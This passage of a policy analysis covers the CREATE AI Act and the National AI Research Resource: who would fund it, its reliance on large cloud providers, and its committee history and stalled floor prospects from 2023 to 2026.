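The bar applies only to organizations whose people use the NAIRR, so it would not affect corporate donors or sellers. Microsoft, which has offices in China, could keep supplying computing to a program that might exclude Duke. Congress may have reasons to treat users and suppliers differently, but the difference looks more like a drafting accident.

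### Who would pay

In 2025 CRA worried that an unfunded NAIRR would take money from NSF's other programs. The same article quoted the sponsors, who said they would keep costs down by having partners contribute computing, data, models and teaching tools, using "existing infrastructure to maximize access and minimize cost". MeriTalk (2025), a news site on government technology, took this to mean that the NAIRR would operate on donations instead of new federal money. However, the bill only permits donations, and it ties the free tier to appropriated funds.

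The pilot is decent evidence for the sponsors' position. It reached hundreds of projects without a new national computing system, and NSF credited the pilot's quick start to existing investments in high-performance computing. For example, the Department of Energy contributed time on its Summit supercomputer.

NSF has also found a fairly cheap way to coordinate the work. On September 1, 2026, it announced an operations center that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch put the award at $35 million over five years. NSF made the award without waiting for the CREATE AI Act.

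So far, a university has received the clearest financial gain from the NAIRR. The San Diego center belongs to the University of California, which had lobbied for the bill, so companies were not the only supporters with something to gain. The Task Force had included a professor from UC San Diego and the head of the Texas center. These ties aren't evidence of favoritism, because NSF chose the winner by competition and two experienced supercomputing centers were natural candidates.

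The center doesn't resolve CRA's objection, because its award covers coordination, a web portal, training and user support. NSF ruled out using the money to buy or operate the main computing hardware. Somebody still has to pay for that hardware and replace it as it ages. Donors can also stop contributing. Nvidia committed to two years, and neither House text would require a company to renew.

The 2026 substitute reduces the risk to NSF's budget. With no deadline and no detailed list of minimum resources, NSF could run a modest NAIRR without spending much. But this protects NSF by promising researchers less. CRA's members would avoid an expensive mandate and might get a NAIRR not much bigger than the pilot.

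### Dependence on large cloud companies

Another objection is that the NAIRR would strengthen the companies whose dominance it is supposed to offset. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups critical of the technology industry, raised it in 2021, when the government asked for comments on the plan. If NSF buys cloud time, public money goes to the largest providers. If the providers donate credits instead, researchers build on those companies' systems and may have to pay to continue when the credits run out.

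The objection has some merit. Nvidia and Microsoft made up nearly 90% of the commitments to the pilot with a stated dollar value, and a project built around one company's software can be expensive to move. Donors can also choose which research to support. Anthropic limited its offer to climate projects, and Meta's collaboration is subject to the licenses for its models. The problem is worse for safety research, because a scientist testing a company's model may depend on that company for access.

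But without the NAIRR, researchers would usually still depend on these companies. They would probably have to pay for the same cloud services, ask the company for credits directly or give up the project. A public program at least puts NSF between the donor and the researcher, and it can offer government machines and open models alongside commercial ones. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, for example, gave the pilot access to open models, data and training software.

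Foushee's amendment could also help if interoperability made it easier to move work between providers. The substitute's open-source provision would help less, since it covers only tools for administering the NAIRR.

NSF's summaries of the pilot don't include how much the cloud companies earn from the program, or how total computing is split among public machines, donated credits and purchased cloud time. The Act might not fix this, because both House texts would require NSF to publish only the "categories" of resources and of their sources, which NSF could do without naming a company or a sum.

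## What Congress did with the bill, 2023 to 2026

Committees approved the CREATE AI Act twice in 2024 and once in 2026, but as far as the public record shows, neither the full House nor the full Senate has voted on it.

| Step | 118th Congress | 119th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| House introduction | July 28, 2023 | March 26, 2025 |
| Senate introduction | July 27, 2023 | April 29, 2026 |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Approved July 31, 2024, 19–7 | No action listed by June 2026 |
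| House Science Committee | Approved Sept. 11, 2024, voice vote | Approved June 25, 2026, 29–0 |
| House cosponsors | 68 | 34 |
| House floor vote | None | None by Sept. 17, 2026 |

### Two committee approvals in 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee planned to take up S. 2714 in May 2024 but pulled it from the agenda, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The committee also pulled the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have put the U.S. AI Safety Institute into law. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) attributed repeated delays to policy and scheduling conflicts. Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda, and an industry source told Axios that the amendments could take up hours.

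The committee finally met on July 31. It adopted a replacement text from Senator Young and approved the bill by 19 votes to 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). Every other bill it approved that day passed by voice vote, including the AI Safety Institute bill that Cruz had tried hardest to change, so at least one senator evidently wanted a recorded vote on the CREATE AI Act.

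The committee's summary doesn't name the seven opponents. Cruz was probably one of them, judging by his opening statement, which the committee's Republicans titled *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He argued that AI companies exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government and then applauded the rules those people wrote. He also mocked the idea that American AI, which private individuals had built without government help, now needed it to succeed.

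Cruz did not mention the CREATE AI Act by name. The bill would not regulate anyone, so his charge of regulatory capture fits it poorly. His complaint about government help is more relevant, although the help would go to university researchers more than to the industry he was praising.

The House Science Committee had less trouble, approving H.R. 5077 and eight other bills by voice vote on September 11, 2024. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, said in its *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* that the bills would advance AI "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations".

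The committee also added money through a replacement text offered by Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat. The text authorized $430 million a year from fiscal 2025 through 2030, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). The total, nearly $2.6 billion, is almost exactly what the Task Force had proposed. No other version of the bill, in either chamber, has included a dollar figure.

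Lofgren said her text would also give NSF more flexibility and fit the program into existing interagency structures. So the move toward a simpler NAIRR began with a Democrat, before the 2025 budget fights. The 2026 House text apparently includes parts of hers but not the $430 million.

H.R. 5077 finished with 68 cosponsors, 56 Democrats and 12 Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), which tracks science legislation. The committee vote was the bill's last recorded step.

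### Why the bill died in 2024

In September, before the election, DLA Piper wrote that the House bills faced an uncertain future because of the calendar, not because they were controversial. With little floor time left, the best chance was to attach the bill to something Congress had to pass, either a spending package or the annual defense authorization bill. Supporters had reason to be hopeful about the defense bill, since Congress had used one to create the Task Force.

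The election made this harder. Republicans had won the Senate and were on course to keep the House, so they could wait a few weeks and write AI bills on their own terms. Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left in the year and expected Democrats to focus on confirming judges.

The CREATE AI Act was nonetheless among the candidates for the defense bill, according to Engine's *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024). Engine, which represents startups, had signed the trade groups' September 2024 letter. Negotiators released the bill's final text on December 7 without the Act. The law firm K&L Gates noted in *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) that the defense bill was expected to be the last vehicle for AI bills in that Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had also been working on a package of AI bills to attach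 to must-pass legislation, but the package never came together, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election (quoted in Axios, *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review*, 2024). Schumer had an obvious interest in blaming Republicans, but Axios' own reporting partly supports him. It found that a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. Cruz said he saw these measures as an extension of the Biden administration's and Democrats' regulatory approach.

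Axios did not list the CREATE AI Act among the bills that Cruz blocked, and its main example was the AI Safety Institute bill. But the NAIRR pilot came out of the same Biden executive order that Cruz was attacking, which made it easy to lump in with the rest. (The law that set up the Task Force dates from Trump's first term.)

I don't think the two explanations really compete.

When little floor time remains, a Senate bill usually needs unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Seven senators had opposed the CREATE AI Act in committee, so it was unlikely to get that consent, and leaders had more urgent uses for the remaining days. Neither Axios nor DLA Piper mentioned cost as an obstacle, though the House and Senate would still have had to agree on whether to keep Lofgren's $430 million a year.

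On December 17, Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell reported S. 2714 to the Senate without a written report, and it went on the calendar as number 721, according to FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024*. This was a formality by then, and the bill died when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

### The second attempt

Obernolte and Beyer introduced H.R. 2385 in March 2025, in what CRA called a harder political climate under the Trump administration. The House Science Committee took no recorded action on it for 15 months. The Senate had no version until April 2026.

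The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, according to the committee's own record and the trade groups' letter posted by SIIA (2024). FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, published when the senators reintroduced the bill in 2026, says Heinrich led it out of the committee "last year", but there was no Senate bill to approve in 2025.

By early September 2026, H.R. 2385 had 34 cosponsors, half as many as its predecessor. Counting Obernolte, LegiScan listed 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans, a larger Republican share than the earlier bill had.

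The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. Members first adopted Obernolte's replacement text and Foushee's interoperability amendment, both by voice vote, according to the committee. Obernolte argued that as AI models need more computing power, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

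A unanimous vote is better than 19–7, but members had little to oppose because the text set no funding level and no firm duty to build anything. At the same meeting, the committee did approve specific sums for other programs. It approved the NSF AI Education Act, which would authorize about $1.06 billion a year from fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). It also approved $20 million a year for the federal AI standards center, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Obernolte proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, and he offered no figure for the NAIRR.

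The Senate bill is further behind. In June, AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* listed five cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, which handled the earlier Senate bill, and a chair largely decides what a committee considers. Young may help as lead sponsor because he is a Republican and steered the 2024 text through that committee. Rounds, the other Republican among the four original sponsors, has also tried to distance the bill from Biden, saying in the release from the Office of Senator Todd Young that it would help the NAIRR meet the goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan.

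### What the administration did without a law

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, kept the NAIRR even though Trump had revoked the executive order behind the pilot. It recommended that agencies work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the pilot, and that they lay the groundwork for a lean, lasting organization to run the NAIRR. NSF then invited bids for an operations center and announced the winner in September 2026.

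This is useful evidence that the administration wanted some kind of NAIRR, but weaker evidence that it wanted the CREATE AI Act, because agencies could carry out both recommendations under their existing powers. The recommendations may even have made the bill less urgent, since NSF was expanding its work on the NAIRR without a new law.

For fiscal 2026, Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's funding by more than half, to about $3.9 billion. Congress did not accept a cut that large, but the request shows why CRA worried about giving NSF a new program without new money.

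### Larger bills that include the NAIRR

The NAIRR also appears in two much larger AI proposals. One is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on June 4, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Section 423 would establish the NAIRR. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also put other existing federal AI programs into law and override state AI laws for three years.

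The other is a legislative package from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which covers the NAIRR in Title X. Blackburn wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. But Trump and Cruz appeared reluctant to back her, partly because the House was advancing its own bills on AI and children's online safety, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP also expected Blackburn, who was running for governor, to leave Congress after the midterms.

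Few members of Congress oppose the CREATE AI Act, but leaders have never made time for it. Including it in a larger package could solve that problem. Many companies want a single set of federal AI rules, and Trump supported overriding state AI laws. If Congress reached a deal on federal rules, the CREATE AI Act could pass as a minor part of it and might help win over Democrats who want more public research.

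But preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has a worse record in Congress than the NAIRR. In July 2025, the Senate blocked an attempt to add it to the tax and spending package. That December, negotiators left it out of the defense bill after strong resistance from both parties, despite Trump's support, according to MeriTalk. The three-year limit in the Obernolte-Trahan draft may soften the opposition, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group has already complained that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

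A package also has to go through more committees. The House sent H.R. 2385 to one committee and H.R. 8516, an April 2026 bill that LegiScan lists as related, to seven.

For now the sponsors have avoided the worst of this by keeping the CREATE AI Act alive as a separate bill. Obernolte leads both efforts, so he can advance the NAIRR on its own if the larger draft fails. In July 2026, House members also introduced the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced AI as a stand-alone bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

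### Where the bill stands

In mid-September 2026, some House Democrats urged Speaker Johnson to delay the coming recess until the House passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026), but he did not. As of September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House then left early and was not due back until after the November midterms (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, NPR, 2026).

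As of the latest confirmed status, H.R. 2385 has been approved by its committee and is waiting for a floor vote. The bill was further along in September 2024, when committees in both chambers had approved it. To become law, it would need to pass the House and Senate in identical form, and the current House and Senate texts differ on who would run the NAIRR and on whether NSF must first judge the pilot successful. Leaders could still settle those differences in a year-end package, but they had the same option in 2024. If Congress does not finish before its session ends on January 3, 2027, both bills will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
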